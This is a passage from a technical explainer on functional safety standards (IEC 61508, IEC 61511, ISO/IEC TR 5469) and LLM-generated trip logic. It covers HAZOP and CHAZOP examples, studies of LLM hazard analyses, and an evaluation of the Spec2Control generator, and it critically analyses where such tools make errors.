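Software can take over much of the testing. Marszal would have an LLM write test scripts, often in Python, that people can read and that run the same way every time. A script can wait out a 30-minute purge timer overnight, whereas having five engineers do it is expensive. His company, which sells software for managing safety requirements, is also looking at LLM tools that compare a program with its SRS and flag differences. The clause permits these uses because it lets the reviewer use tools. But they are weak checks if the model that misread the SRS also writes the expected results.

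### Systematic capability and independent assessment

Systematic capability is IEC 61508's measure of protection against built-in mistakes. A rating from SC 1 to SC 4 indicates confidence that a component's design and development avoid and control systematic faults well enough for the SIL of the same number. Systematic capability is separate from the hardware's probability of failure on demand (PFD), and a SIL 2 trip has to meet the requirements for both. A controller's SC 3 certification does not cover the program that an engineer loads into it.

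Two components of SC 1 can together count as SC 2 if a failure of one does not defeat the function and they are sufficiently independent. Language models often share errors, so two programs from one model would be a poor basis for claiming SC 2.

A plant needs a functional safety assessment before start-up. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires more independent assessors as the SIL rises, from at least an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4. Marszal regards the assessment as an audit in which the assessors spot-check the work instead of verifying every line again. They therefore depend on the records. If the records held only a generated program, a prompt and a note that all tests passed, the assessors would have little to examine.

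### Why the standards do not count software failures

The introduction to the 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* states that "the probability of occurrence of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified". It still allows a company to consider the target for a safety function achieved if the company has met all the standard's requirements. The number in the SIL table therefore rests partly on a hardware calculation and partly on trust in a development process.

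According to *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 names 16 desirable properties of safety software, including completeness, correctness, simplicity, predictability, freedom from common cause faults and the ability to be safely modified. These properties are supposed to emerge from more than 200 requirements on how people specify, write and test the software, rather than being designed in one by one. The post leaves open whether this will still be possible for AI-generated code.

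An engineer can check some of the properties in the finished program, whoever wrote it, such as whether a short function block diagram is simple. Others depend on the history of the work, such as a traceable record of how the team closed each issue, and a team can create that record for an LLM-generated program too. The harder problem is that the requirements come from what the draft standard calls "experience and judgement", and that experience is overwhelmingly with human programmers. If an LLM makes different mistakes, such as inventing a plausible function that the controller does not have, techniques that worked well on human programs may work less well on its output.

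One alternative would be to treat the program as a black box and count its failures. Suppose that a trip fails on a share p of demands and that demands are independent. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance has fallen to 5%, an unbroken run of n successes gives 95% confidence that the PFD is no higher than p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

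n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| PFD to demonstrate | Failure-free demands | Position in the SIL table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | border of SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | border of SIL 2 and SIL 3 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | border of SIL 3 and SIL 4 |

For small p, n is roughly 3/p. The reactor trip has a PFD of 0.005 and needs 598 demands. With the loop and alarm figures used earlier, demands occur about once a century, so collecting the evidence would take about 60,000 years.

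A single failure would raise the number of tests needed for a PFD of 0.01 from 299 to 473. In practice the setback would be worse, because engineers would correct the program after the failure. The count would then restart from zero, since the corrected version is a new program.

A simulator can produce 30,000 demands overnight, but the formula holds only if they resemble real demands, because p is the share of real demands that meet a condition the program handles wrongly. A trip program always gives the same answer from the same starting state and inputs, so 3,000 identical temperature ramps from the same state count as one test. Each run also needs a correct expected result. Simulated demands are useful for finding faults but give a poor estimate of how many remain.

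A benchmark score averages over many programs, so it also doesn't show how failures are spread among them. Suppose generator A writes 1,000 trip programs, of which 990 always work and ten never do, while generator B writes 1,000 programs that each fail on one demand in 100. The average PFD is 0.01 in both cases, but each of A's programs has a PFD of either 0 or 1. One realistic test demand per program would expose all ten of A's bad programs but only about ten of B's 1,000.

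Benchmarks also use few tests. If a benchmark counts a program as correct after ten random tests, the same formula shows only, at 95% confidence, that the program fails on at most about 26% of such inputs, which for a safety function falls short even of SIL 1.

### Tools whose output reaches the controller

IEC 61508 also has rules for off-line support tools, the software that engineers use during development. The 2010 edition sorts these tools into three classes by the harm an error in one could do.

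| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Conventional example | Possible LLM use |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the executable program | Text editor | Summarising meeting notes |
| T2 | Leave a fault undiscovered, but not create one | Test or analysis tool | Writing test cases |
| T3 | Put a fault into the executable program | Compiler | Writing trip logic |

An LLM that drafts the SRS is harder to classify. The standard lists requirements tools that generate no code as examples of T1, but the model's wording can still lead to a wrong threshold in the program.

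The documentation for a T2 or T3 tool must define its behaviour and any limits on its use. The company must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail, and take measures against those failures. A T3 tool also needs evidence that it conforms to its documentation. This evidence can be a history of successful use on similar work, a documented validation with test cases and results, or both. Each new version needs qualification, though evidence from an earlier version can carry over if the new one is unlikely to contain significant new faults. If the company can't obtain evidence of conformity, it must have effective measures to control safety system failures caused by faults in the tool.

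IEC 61511 is less specific than IEC 61508. Clause 12.6 requires a company to choose methods and tools that, among other things, minimise the risk of introducing faults, reveal faults already present and provide evidence of quality. A plant that programs in a limited variability language can therefore argue for using an LLM without mentioning T3, but a vendor that builds an LLM into the programming software of a certified safety controller would probably have to address it.

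### A tool to qualify or an author to check

These rules can be read as classing an LLM that writes trip logic as a T3 tool. The definition supports this reading because the LLM's output contributes to the executable program. The scope of the draft third part also supports it, because it covers software "used to develop a safety-related system". Under this reading, the company has to show that the model conforms to its documentation before anyone relies on it.

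The alternative is to treat the model as an untrusted author. Teams do not qualify a junior engineer as a T3 tool, or the textbook from which the engineer copies a voting circuit, and on this reading they need not qualify the model either. Instead, the team verifies the whole draft and does not count the model's use as evidence that the program is correct. Supporters can point out that clause 12 sets requirements for the program, and that a program's correctness does not depend on who or what wrote it.

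Changing model versions are a serious problem if the LLM is treated as a tool. A supplier may replace a hosted model several times a year, and its customers may have no say in the timing. Validation results for one version are weak evidence about the next, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the announced improvements. If a model's weights can be downloaded, a company could run a fixed version on its own computers. It would then have to keep that version for as long as it wants to use the evidence, even as better models come out. If the LLM is treated as an author, a new version leaves the approved program untouched. If an engineer uses a newer model to change the program five years later, the team has to analyse and test the change like any other modification.

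Variable output is also a bigger problem if the LLM is treated as a tool than if it is treated as an untrusted author. A compiler that works correctly preserves the meaning of the source code, and its makers can test it against the definition of the language. An LLM may answer the same request with two different programs, one right and one wrong. Even if the company removes the randomness, a slightly different wording of the SRS can lead to a different result. Usually no document defines what the model should write for every possible SRS, so conformity to documentation has little meaning. If the LLM is treated as an untrusted author, the variation stops mattering once the team freezes one draft and verifies it. Agreement between several drafts is not good evidence of correctness, because models repeat their mistakes too often.

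The standards require people who do safety work to be competent, and competence includes training, experience and responsibility for the result. Treating the LLM as the program's author is hard to reconcile with this requirement because an LLM is not competent in this sense. A human engineer must therefore adopt the draft as their own work and understand it well enough to have written it, and a second competent person must review it. Treating the LLM as a tool also requires competent people, but they can rely on it for part of the work, as they do with a compiler. Marszal expects LLMs to absorb narrow programming specialties and wants engineers who understand the whole path from hazard to finished code. If models write most of the programs, it is unclear where those engineers will get their practice.

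Another objection to the author reading is that it relies entirely on finding faults after the program is written, whereas both standards also require a company to avoid introducing them. An unreliable generator combined with excellent tests satisfies only the requirement to find faults, and no set of tests finds them all.

For trip programs, the two readings lead to nearly the same work today. A company that classes its LLM as T3 will struggle to produce the evidence of conformity and will have to control the effects of the model's faults instead, mostly by checking all of its output. The readings differ in what the company could save later. Engineers do not normally check the machine code from a well-qualified compiler line by line, but an untrusted author's work always needs a full check, so an LLM in this role saves only drafting time. A generator with fixed rules has better prospects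 as a qualified tool, and CERN built one to clause 12 without a language model.

### What the standards now contain on AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 predates LLMs. Its table of software design techniques includes AI for correcting faults in a running system and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers AI more fully but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. Its scope explicitly includes AI systems used to design and develop safety functions.

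The report classifies each application by the role of the AI, its usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making its decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Serves only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Serves only in development, for a function that cannot |
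| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Lies outside the safety function, with enough separation that it cannot affect it |

An LLM that writes the reactor's trip appears to belong in B1, since the finished trip acts without human intervention. An LLM that chooses settings for the cooling loop would fit C, because a badly tuned loop puts more demands on the trip.

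The technology class describes how well existing methods can deal with the AI itself. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but suitable additional methods exist. For class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods. A present-day LLM is not in class I, because its behaviour comes from training data and no specification describes it in full. Whether it belongs in class II or III depends on how much weight one gives to checks on its output. The best argument for focusing on the trip program it writes is that the program is ordinary software, which engineers can review under existing standards.

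TR 5469 also warns about models that keep learning, because their behaviour moves away from what the developers tested. The warning concerns AI inside safety functions, but the same problem makes a hosted LLM difficult to qualify as a tool.

A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. According to the notice from BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is still writing it. One part gives examples of application, including AI that designs, develops and verifies safety functions. If that part covers program generation in any detail, it could settle which of the two readings is correct.

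The third edition of IEC 61508 will leave most of the subject to these documents. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a standards catalogue entry, the first part clarifies the position of AI in its scope and otherwise refers to external guidance. It also adds more detailed requirements on competence and on the independence of people who do assurance work. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies the first part to class I technology, and to class II in combination with TS 22440, but does not list class III. The draft scope of the third part, also published by BSI, lists all three classes, so the drafts left the status of class III unclear.

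The changes for tools are more concrete. Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* lists new requirements for off-line support tools in an Annex H, along with requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change). In the 2025 draft, the annex is mandatory. It classifies a tool by how a project uses it and covers configuration management, evidence from past use and the evidence required for each level of confidence. Classifying tools by use would suit generated logic better than a single T3 label, because an LLM that drafts a program for full independent checking might need less evidence than one whose output goes almost directly into the controller.

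Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026, and in mid-November Genorma still listed the new edition as in development. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. Until then, the 2010 edition and its three tool classes apply.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, non-binding guidance on AI in the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. It calls for human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms, and advises against letting LLMs make safety decisions in these systems.

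A trip program that an LLM drafts offline contains decisions, such as what the trip should do when a thermocouple reads 0 °C, even though the LLM does not decide when the feed valve closes. A company that follows the agencies' advice would have an engineer make that decision about the thermocouple and write it into the SRS before the LLM generates the draft.

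## Hazard studies and errors in the specification

An engineer can write a rule for the 0 °C reading into the SRS only if someone has considered that the thermocouple might burn out. Gaps like this in specifications caused accidents long before LLMs. The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examined 34 control system incidents in *Out of control* (2003) and traced the largest share to the specification. A trade report, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, gives the full breakdown, and its percentages match whole numbers of incidents that add up to 34.

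| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The analysis dates from the 1995 first edition, though HSE considers the findings still valid. The sample is also small, so even if the incidents were selected at random, the true share caused primarily by specification errors could be from about 29% to 61%. Still, an LLM that never made a programming mistake would have removed the primary cause of only five of these incidents, and perhaps some of the seven that followed later changes.

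A program can meet its specification and still be unsafe. The chapter *Control* in *What Went Wrong?*, a book about process plant accidents, describes a firewater supply with a low-pressure alarm. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm was specified to detect low pressure, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available. Testing the alarm against its specification would not have revealed a fault. Specifications in benchmarks for generated control programs also contain defects.

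### A HAZOP on the feed line

A HAZOP gives a team the chance to notice such gaps before anyone writes a program. NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), from the state government of New South Wales in Australia, recommends a team of about five to eight people and an experienced chair who is independent of the operator. They work from a piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of the vessels, pipes, valves and instruments, and take one pipe at a time:

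1. The process designer explains what the pipe is for and how it should operate.
2. The chair picks a guide word, and the team looks for possible causes of that deviation.
3. The team works out the consequences and judges whether the existing safeguards are enough.
4. If they are not, the secretary records the problem and the person who will deal with it. The team moves on without trying to solve it.

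In the example reactor, a pump takes liquid reactant from a storage tank and sends it through a flow control valve and then through the shut-off valve that the trip closes. Part of the worksheet could look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flow | Flow control valve sticks open | Reaction gives off heat faster than the jacket removes it | Alarm at 95 °C, trip at 110 °C, relief valve | Check whether the jacket can cope with a fully open valve |
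| Reverse flow | Pump stops while the reactor is under pressure | Reactor contents run back and react in the storage tank | Non-return valve | Consider closing the shut-off valve when the pump stops |
| Other than the intended material | Wrong chemical delivered to the tank | Unknown reaction | None | Test each delivery before unloading |
| Less temperature in the reactor | Cooling valve sticks open | Reactant collects without reacting, then reacts all at once when the vessel warms up | None that acts in time | Block the feed below 60 °C |

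The last row shows an error in the SRS. The trip closes the feed valve at 110 °C, but by then the dangerous quantity of reactant is already in the vessel, which could burst even if the trip program worked perfectly. The calculation for the cooling failure doesn't cover this scenario, which needs a different protective function. The proposed interlock would also happen to stop the feed if its own thermocouple burned out and read 0 °C.

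Experts also make mistakes in these worksheets. The NSW Department of Planning's sample study of an imaginary kerosene refinery lists a failed feed pump as a cause of low flow, although the kerosene flows in by gravity according to the plant description.

### A CHAZOP on the generated trip

The piping diagram shows a temperature transmitter feeding a safety controller, which operates a valve, but the logic that connects the reading to the valve is in the controller's program. For complex control systems, the NSW Department of Planning suggests a separate computer HAZOP, or CHAZOP, and regards the plant's HAZOP as incomplete until a team has reviewed the electronic systems in this or an equivalent way.

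Suppose the SRS says that while the reactor is running, the feed valve must close at 110 °C and stay closed until an operator resets it. It adds that technicians must be able to bypass the trip for maintenance. An LLM might write this in Structured Text:

```
IF Mode = RUN AND NOT Bypass THEN
    IF Temp >= 110.0 THEN
        Tripped := TRUE;
    END_IF;
END_IF;
IF Reset THEN
    Tripped := FALSE;
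END_IF;
FeedValve := NOT Tripped;   (* TRUE opens the valve *)
```

In a simple test, the engineer raises the simulated temperature to 110 °C and the valve closes. The valve stays closed when the temperature falls and opens when the engineer presses reset. The program passes the test, and the CHAZOP team then starts asking about deviations.

When a sensor fault makes `Temp` read 0 °C, as in the burnout example, the program leaves the valve open because `Temp` doesn't show whether the transmitter is working. The team has to decide what the trip should do with a reading outside the normal range. A reading that freezes at 80 °C, like the stuck gauge at Buncefield, is harder to detect because it looks normal. Catching it takes a second sensor or a check that the temperature moves when the feed or cooling changes.

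Next the team considers a power cut. A Boolean variable in IEC 61131-3 starts as FALSE unless the programmer specifies otherwise. If the reactor trips, loses power and cools to 105 °C, `Tripped` is FALSE when the power returns, and the valve reopens without anyone pressing reset. This violates the SRS, but the simple test did not reveal it because it did not include a restart. Setting the initial value of `Tripped` to TRUE would fix the fault, but a reviewer can easily overlook that setting because it is in the variable list above the program.

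A mode change can disable the trip. If an operator switches from RUN to CLEANING while the reactor is still hot, the program stops checking the temperature but doesn't close the feed valve. If the controller restarts in IDLE mode after the power cut, the valve opens and nothing protects the reactor. The phrase "while the reactor is running" in the SRS is ambiguous, so someone has to specify which modes it covers and whether feed can flow in the others.

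The bypass has no time limit and no alarm. A technician who sets it to replace a thermocouple and then forgets it could leave the reactor without a trip for months. HSE's *Maintenance error* lists leaving safety features disconnected as a common maintenance failure. The team might require the bypass to expire after an hour and to sound an alarm while active.

If the valve seizes open, the program sets `FeedValve` to FALSE and takes no further action. It does not detect that the valve is still open. A position switch could trigger an alarm if the valve has not closed within five seconds, and the program could also cut off the reactant by stopping the feed pump.

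Reading the code reveals another fault. If the reset button sticks, the program sets `Tripped` to TRUE and then back to FALSE within the same scan, so the valve never closes. Swapping the two blocks would give the trip priority over the reset.

To find all this, the team needs the program text, the start values, the list of variables that survive a power cut, the order in which tasks run, the modes, and every place in the code that can write to an output. It also needs to know which signals share an input or output card, because the failure of one card can disable several channels at once, as the NSW Department of Planning warns.

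Generated logic complicates the first step of the method because there is no designer to explain the program. An LLM can supply an explanation, but it may describe what such a program should do instead of what this one does. The engineer who adopted the draft has to explain it line by line, and any line the engineer can't explain counts as a finding. It makes sense to ask the same questions about the SRS before generating code, since most of the answers belong there.

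### LLMs that fill in the worksheet

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini) produce HAZOP worksheets from one piping diagram and a standard prompt. All four scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even if 37% of those were valid, a team would keep about 13 and reject 21.

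The two scores can differ because phrases such as "cooling valve fails open" and "cooling valve fails closed" share nearly every word but have opposite consequences. The validity rate also does not measure omissions, since a worksheet can contain only valid rows and still omit the one about unreacted feed in a cold reactor.

Lee and colleagues also found that the proposed safeguards were mostly procedural. An instruction to check the cooling valve daily is cheap, but it would rarely qualify as an independent protection layer. A list of such measures could leave a plant without a trip it needs. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so the share of valid scenarios would probably be higher today.

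Newer process studies give fewer numbers. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, generated about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. If a team spends five minutes on each row, review takes about 17 hours, or four to five half-day sessions, so the time saved on drafting is a small part of the total. Because few industrial worksheets are available as references, Liang and Sin evaluated the results by comparing workflows and using expert opinion. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried several prompting techniques on a portable water production system and had experts on the system judge the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the results.

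The largest test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses of cars, all about a vehicle that produces drive force when it should not. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, had to describe the hazard in each traffic situation and then classify the risk under ISO 26262, the automotive functional safety standard. With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The best score for reproducing the experts' chain of causes was 0.2. A frequent failure was leaving out the detail that made the situation dangerous.

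The models also classified risk poorly. The best score was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare risk classes as much weight as common ones. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models put 41.0% of safety-relevant cases in the lowest class, which carries no safety integrity requirement, compared with 14.9% without it. The equivalent mistake in a process plant would be to conclude that the reactor needs no trip. The percentages don't carry over to process plants, because reactors differ from cars and process plants normally derive the required risk reduction from a LOPA. But these are recent models, and they had the same problem with context that the cold reactor poses.

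In *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025), a generative model struggled to consistently categorise 800 recommendations from process hazard analyses.

Simulation can also fill in the rows. *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, a tool from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, simulates equipment failures and writes worksheet rows from the results. A process simulator is less likely than a language model to get the direction of a temperature change wrong, but the tool covers only the failure modes that someone has enabled. According to the literature review *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), most implementations of these methods are still concepts, prototypes or limited pilots.

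### An extra reviewer or the only list

There is a good case for using an LLM as an extra reviewer. The cheapest model in the experiment by Lee and colleagues cost about one cent per worksheet. The NSW Department of Planning admits that HAZOP sessions are tedious, and tedium doesn't affect an LLM. If the team has already finished its own list, the LLM's suggestions may reveal a missing trip, and a wrong one wastes only a few minutes.

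Some evidence supports using LLMs in hazard studies. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) combined ChatGPT with expert feedback on four machinery risk analyses. The results agreed fully with the reference analyses and added scenarios. However, the feedback may have supplied some of the answers, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

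Letting the model write the first list is riskier, because people who review a list tend to check what is on it. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models this effect. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and an AI finds 65%. When the engineer starts from the AI's list, four factors reduce the chance of finding what the AI missed:

- The list narrows the engineer's view to 80% of the possible hazards.
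- Only 30% of the effort goes into looking for new ones.
- The engineer keeps 70% of the findings that the AI did not have.
- Managers cut the available time to 60%.

Multiplying these factors leaves the engineer with about 10% of their normal ability. The engineer then finds 0.10 × 0.85, or about 8.6%, of the hazards that the AI missed. Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68 of all hazards, which is less than the engineer would find alone. If the engineer finishes a list first and the AI then looks for gaps, the total in the model is 90%.

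The ranking depends on these inputs, which Siddique chose for illustration and did not measure. Siddique states that starting from the AI's list does no harm once the AI finds 74% of the hazards, but the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 84%. Above roughly 91%, starting from the AI's list beats starting from the engineer's. So the model's capability matters as well as the order of work, although Siddique argues otherwise.

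A plant can't tell whether its model finds 91% of the hazards, because nobody has a complete list to compare with. Until someone measures this on real plants, it is safer for the team to list hazards before the model does. This order matters even more if the same LLM will write the control program. A model that leaves thermocouple burnout off its hazard list may well fail to handle it in the code too, and then the hazard study can't catch the omission.

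### When a change reopens the study

Seven of HSE's 34 incidents had their primary cause in a change after commissioning. Management of change is the procedure by which a plant reviews and approves a modification before making it. How much of the hazard study a modification reopens depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the team has to revisit |
|---|---|
| Technicians reload the approved program after a hardware repair | Nothing, if a file comparison shows that it is identical |
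| The supplier releases a new model version and the installed program stays the same | Nothing in the plant's study; any evidence about the old version that the company relies on for future work |
| An LLM regenerates the program from an unchanged SRS | The CHAZOP, for every function that the new code could affect |
| The SRS changes | The HAZOP scenarios behind the changed requirement, then the CHAZOP |
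| A new model, used as a reviewer, suggests a credible hazard that the team had missed | The HAZOP for that part of the plant |

Lowering the reactor's trip from 110 °C to 105 °C gives the operator less time to respond. The operator's alarm sounds at 95 °C, so if the reactor heats up by 1 °C a minute, the operator has 10 minutes instead of 15 to restore cooling before the trip acts. There will be more demands on the trip and more shutdowns, and each restart brings back the risk of feeding a cold reactor. The team should review those scenarios again even if an engineer changes the setting by hand.

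If an LLM regenerates the program for the same purpose, every line may differ, so a text comparison shows little. The engineer can run the old and new programs side by side on the same inputs, including restarts, mode changes and sensor faults, and explain every difference in the outputs. If only a single threshold needs to change, editing the old program is far simpler.

Regenerating the program can also remove a safeguard that an earlier team added. The NSW Department of Planning wants HAZOP records to list existing safeguards even when no action is needed, so that nobody later removes them out of ignorance. Suppose an engineer added the one-hour bypass limit directly to the program at the CHAZOP team's request, and nobody updated the SRS. A model working from the SRS would leave the limit out, and tests based on the SRS would not detect the loss.

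## Spec2Control and the generation of logic from plant descriptions

Programs for normal operation usually start from a control narrative, which describes in prose how the plant should run and is looser than a safety requirements specification (SRS). Specialist contractors write the narrative for the plant's owner and keep it vendor-neutral so that the owner can use it to invite bids. It can run from 5 to more than 500 pages, and Koziolek and colleagues warn that narratives can be inexact, inconsistent and incomplete. Control engineering for a mid-sized plant can take ten people more than a year.

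Spec2Control, described in October 2025, uses an LLM to do much of the work of turning plant descriptions into control logic. ABB is building it into its commercial engineering tools. Most earlier LLM generators wrote Structured Text, but Spec2Control produces function block diagrams, which many plants prefer.

### Seven steps from text to controller

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
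|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Divides the narrative into parts that each suit one diagram | LLM in the design, the user in the prototype |
| 2. Extraction | Takes out the text of one part, with an optional summary | Fixed code, with an LLM for the summary |
| 3. Context | Selects the function blocks, control strategy and existing logic that the part needs | LLM |
| 4. Generation | Writes the diagram in a compact text notation | LLM |
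| 5. Conversion | Translates the notation into a standard or vendor file format and calculates the layout | Fixed code |
| 6. Engineering software | Displays the diagram for correction, additions and tests | Control engineer |
| 7. Operation | Runs the finished logic on every scan | Controller |

A control strategy is a standard arrangement of blocks. Ratio control, for example, keeps two flows in a set proportion. About a dozen strategies cover more than 95% of typical cases, so step 3 mostly consists of identifying the right one and loading its pattern of connections. If the LLM's confidence is low, the engineer can choose the strategy.

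Step 4 is a chain of prompts. The LLM creates and names the blocks, connects them, fills in their settings, and then adds interlocks and alarms. A last prompt checks that the result is complete and well formed. An LLM also does this check, so it could repeat a misreading from earlier in the chain.

The summary in step 2 is a safety risk. It often cuts the text by more than half, and a sentence about what to do when a transmitter fails could look like padding. If the summary drops that sentence, none of the later prompts will contain it.

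### The limits on LT-104

One of the test narratives describes a plant that makes ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, by neutralising nitric acid with ammonia. A ratio controller, FFIC-102, keeps the two feeds to the reactor in proportion. In the narrative, acid may flow only while level transmitter LT-104 shows that the reactor is between 20% and 90% full, a condition engineers call a permissive.

The section on this reactor has about 3,800 characters and ten tags, the equipment names such as LT-104. Spec2Control turns the sentence about the level into logic as follows:

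1. In step 3, the LLM selects ratio control and the blocks it needs. For the transmitter it picks ANALOG_IN, a block for continuous measurements with settings for a low and a high alarm.
2. In step 4, it creates an ANALOG_IN block named LT-104 and sets the alarm limits to 20 and 90.
3. It links the alarms to the ratio controller through OR and NOT functions, so that the inlet valves close when the level rises above 90%.
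4. In step 5, fixed code draws the diagram, which has 11 function blocks and 32 connections.

The generated logic follows the narrative, but a HAZOP team would still have questions. Koziolek and colleagues describe the two limits as preventing overflow and underflow, yet closing an inlet can't stop a vessel from running empty. The team would also ask how an empty reactor gets its first acid if acid may flow only when the level is above 20%. An operator might have to bypass the permissive at every start-up, and forgetting to remove the bypass would also disable the 90% limit.

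If transmitter LT-104 fails and reads 0%, the logic stops the acid, which is the safe response, but if its reading sticks at 60%, the reactor can overfill.

### The test on ten narratives

ABB's customers keep their narratives confidential, so Koziolek and colleagues had an LLM write ten new ones, seven from textbook descriptions and three from images of piping diagrams. The narratives cover plants such as a refinery, a paper mill and a steelworks, in 65 sections of one to three pages each. Experienced control engineers checked them. ABB's block libraries are also confidential, so the team built a simpler library of 13 blocks.

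They then prepared a reference diagram for every section, had experts review it, and compared GPT-5's diagrams with these references.

| What they compared | Correct |
|---|---|
| Control strategy | 100% |
| Function blocks for the strategy | 99.6% |
| Connections for the strategy | 98.6% |
| Alarm settings | 97.1% (168 of 173) |

GPT-5 needed no human help during the runs, and each section cost about $0.63. In one of the wrong connections, it fed a valve's position signal back into a PID controller. It also left out a control valve on a paper mill's digester. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

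This test is easier than a real project. An LLM wrote the narratives and engineers reviewed them before GPT-5 received them, so they contained few of the contradictions found in customers' documents. Their wording may also suit another LLM. Later research reuses the narratives as a benchmark, which gives the systems it tests the same advantage.

ABB also tried Spec2Control on customer projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt plant. Koziolek and colleagues report the same quality on these projects for self-contained sections with one strategy and no sequences, but they give no figures. Each ABB library needed its own set of prompts.

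Spec2Control could not yet generate start-up and shutdown sequences, and its tests did not include merging new logic with existing logic. Both gaps matter for protection. Merging matters because interlocks often connect different parts of a plant. The ammonium nitrate narrative, for instance, also interlocks the ratio controller with a vent scrubber, VS-107. If the scrubber's logic came from a different section, someone would have to make sure the two diagrams fit together.

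### Interlock errors that the score would miss

The comparison covered only connections that belong to the control strategy. GPT-5 got 204 of them right (98.6%), so there were about 207 in all, or three per section. The diagram for the neutralisation reactor alone has 32 connections. Much of what the comparison left out is what Koziolek and colleagues call "glue logic" (Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic), which implements the interlocks.

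They left it out because engineers can write the same condition in many valid ways, so an exact match with the reference would happen only by chance. This is a reasonable objection to comparing the form of two diagrams, but the omission means a dangerous error could leave the score unchanged.

Suppose High is true when LT-104 reads above 90% and Low is true when it reads below 20%. The correct permissive is NOT (High OR Low). A model could easily write (NOT High) OR (NOT Low) instead.

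| Level | High | Low | NOT (High OR Low) | (NOT High) OR (NOT Low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | False | True | Acid blocked | Acid flows |
| 50% | False | False | Acid flows | Acid flows |
| 95% | True | False | Acid blocked | Acid flows |

A level can't be too high and too low at once, so the wrong version never blocks the acid. The diagram would still have the right strategy, blocks, strategy connections and alarm limits, so it would score 100% on all four measures.

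Comparing the diagrams' behaviour instead of their form would solve the problem. A computer can try every combination of true and false inputs on both diagrams and list the cases where the outputs differ. With ten inputs there are only 1,024 combinations. Timers and latches (which hold a value after the input that set it has gone) take more work to compare because their output also depends on earlier scans.

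Koziolek and colleagues report that GPT-5 turned the narratives' separate sentences about interlocks into correct Boolean expressions. This is encouraging because these sentences are probably the most safety-relevant in a narrative. But they don't report how many expressions they checked or how many were correct, so readers can't derive an error rate.

Spec2Control also reports that its small library made some safety features difficult to build, and that GPT-5 then either devised its own logic or left the feature out. Its example is permissive ranges, the same kind of condition as the 20% and 90% limits on LT-104. The paper attributes the problem to the library and describes plans to extend it. A fuller library would help, because commercial blocks can have more than 50 parameters, but every library lacks some function that a customer wants. An engineer would want the generator to stop and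 report the missing function, because a diagram without it still looks finished and a reviewer can overlook the omission.

### Invented and missing alarm limits

In the five wrong alarm settings, GPT-5 either entered a value that was not in the narrative or missed one that was. At the same error rate, about 58 of a plant's 2,000 alarm settings would be wrong.

An error in such a setting can affect the process as well as the operator's screen. The high alarm on LT-104 also closes the inlet valves, so if GPT-5 had entered 99 instead of 90, both the operator's warning and the interlock would have come too late. Analysts would not credit the two as separate layers, because they share a transmitter, but the operators might well believe that they have two safeguards.

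GPT-5 also added blocks and alarm levels that the narratives had left out. Koziolek and colleagues count this as a success because the additions matched what a control engineer would do. But the invented alarm values come from the same tendency to fill gaps, and an engineer can't tell the good guesses from the bad ones by looking at the diagram.

For normal control logic, this may be acceptable if someone reviews each guess. For a trip, IEC 61511 requires someone to resolve the gap in the SRS before programming starts. In both cases, a short fixed program could help by listing every number that appears in the diagram or the narrative but not both. It would have to read the original text, since a summary might omit some of the numbers.

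### The estimate of labour saved

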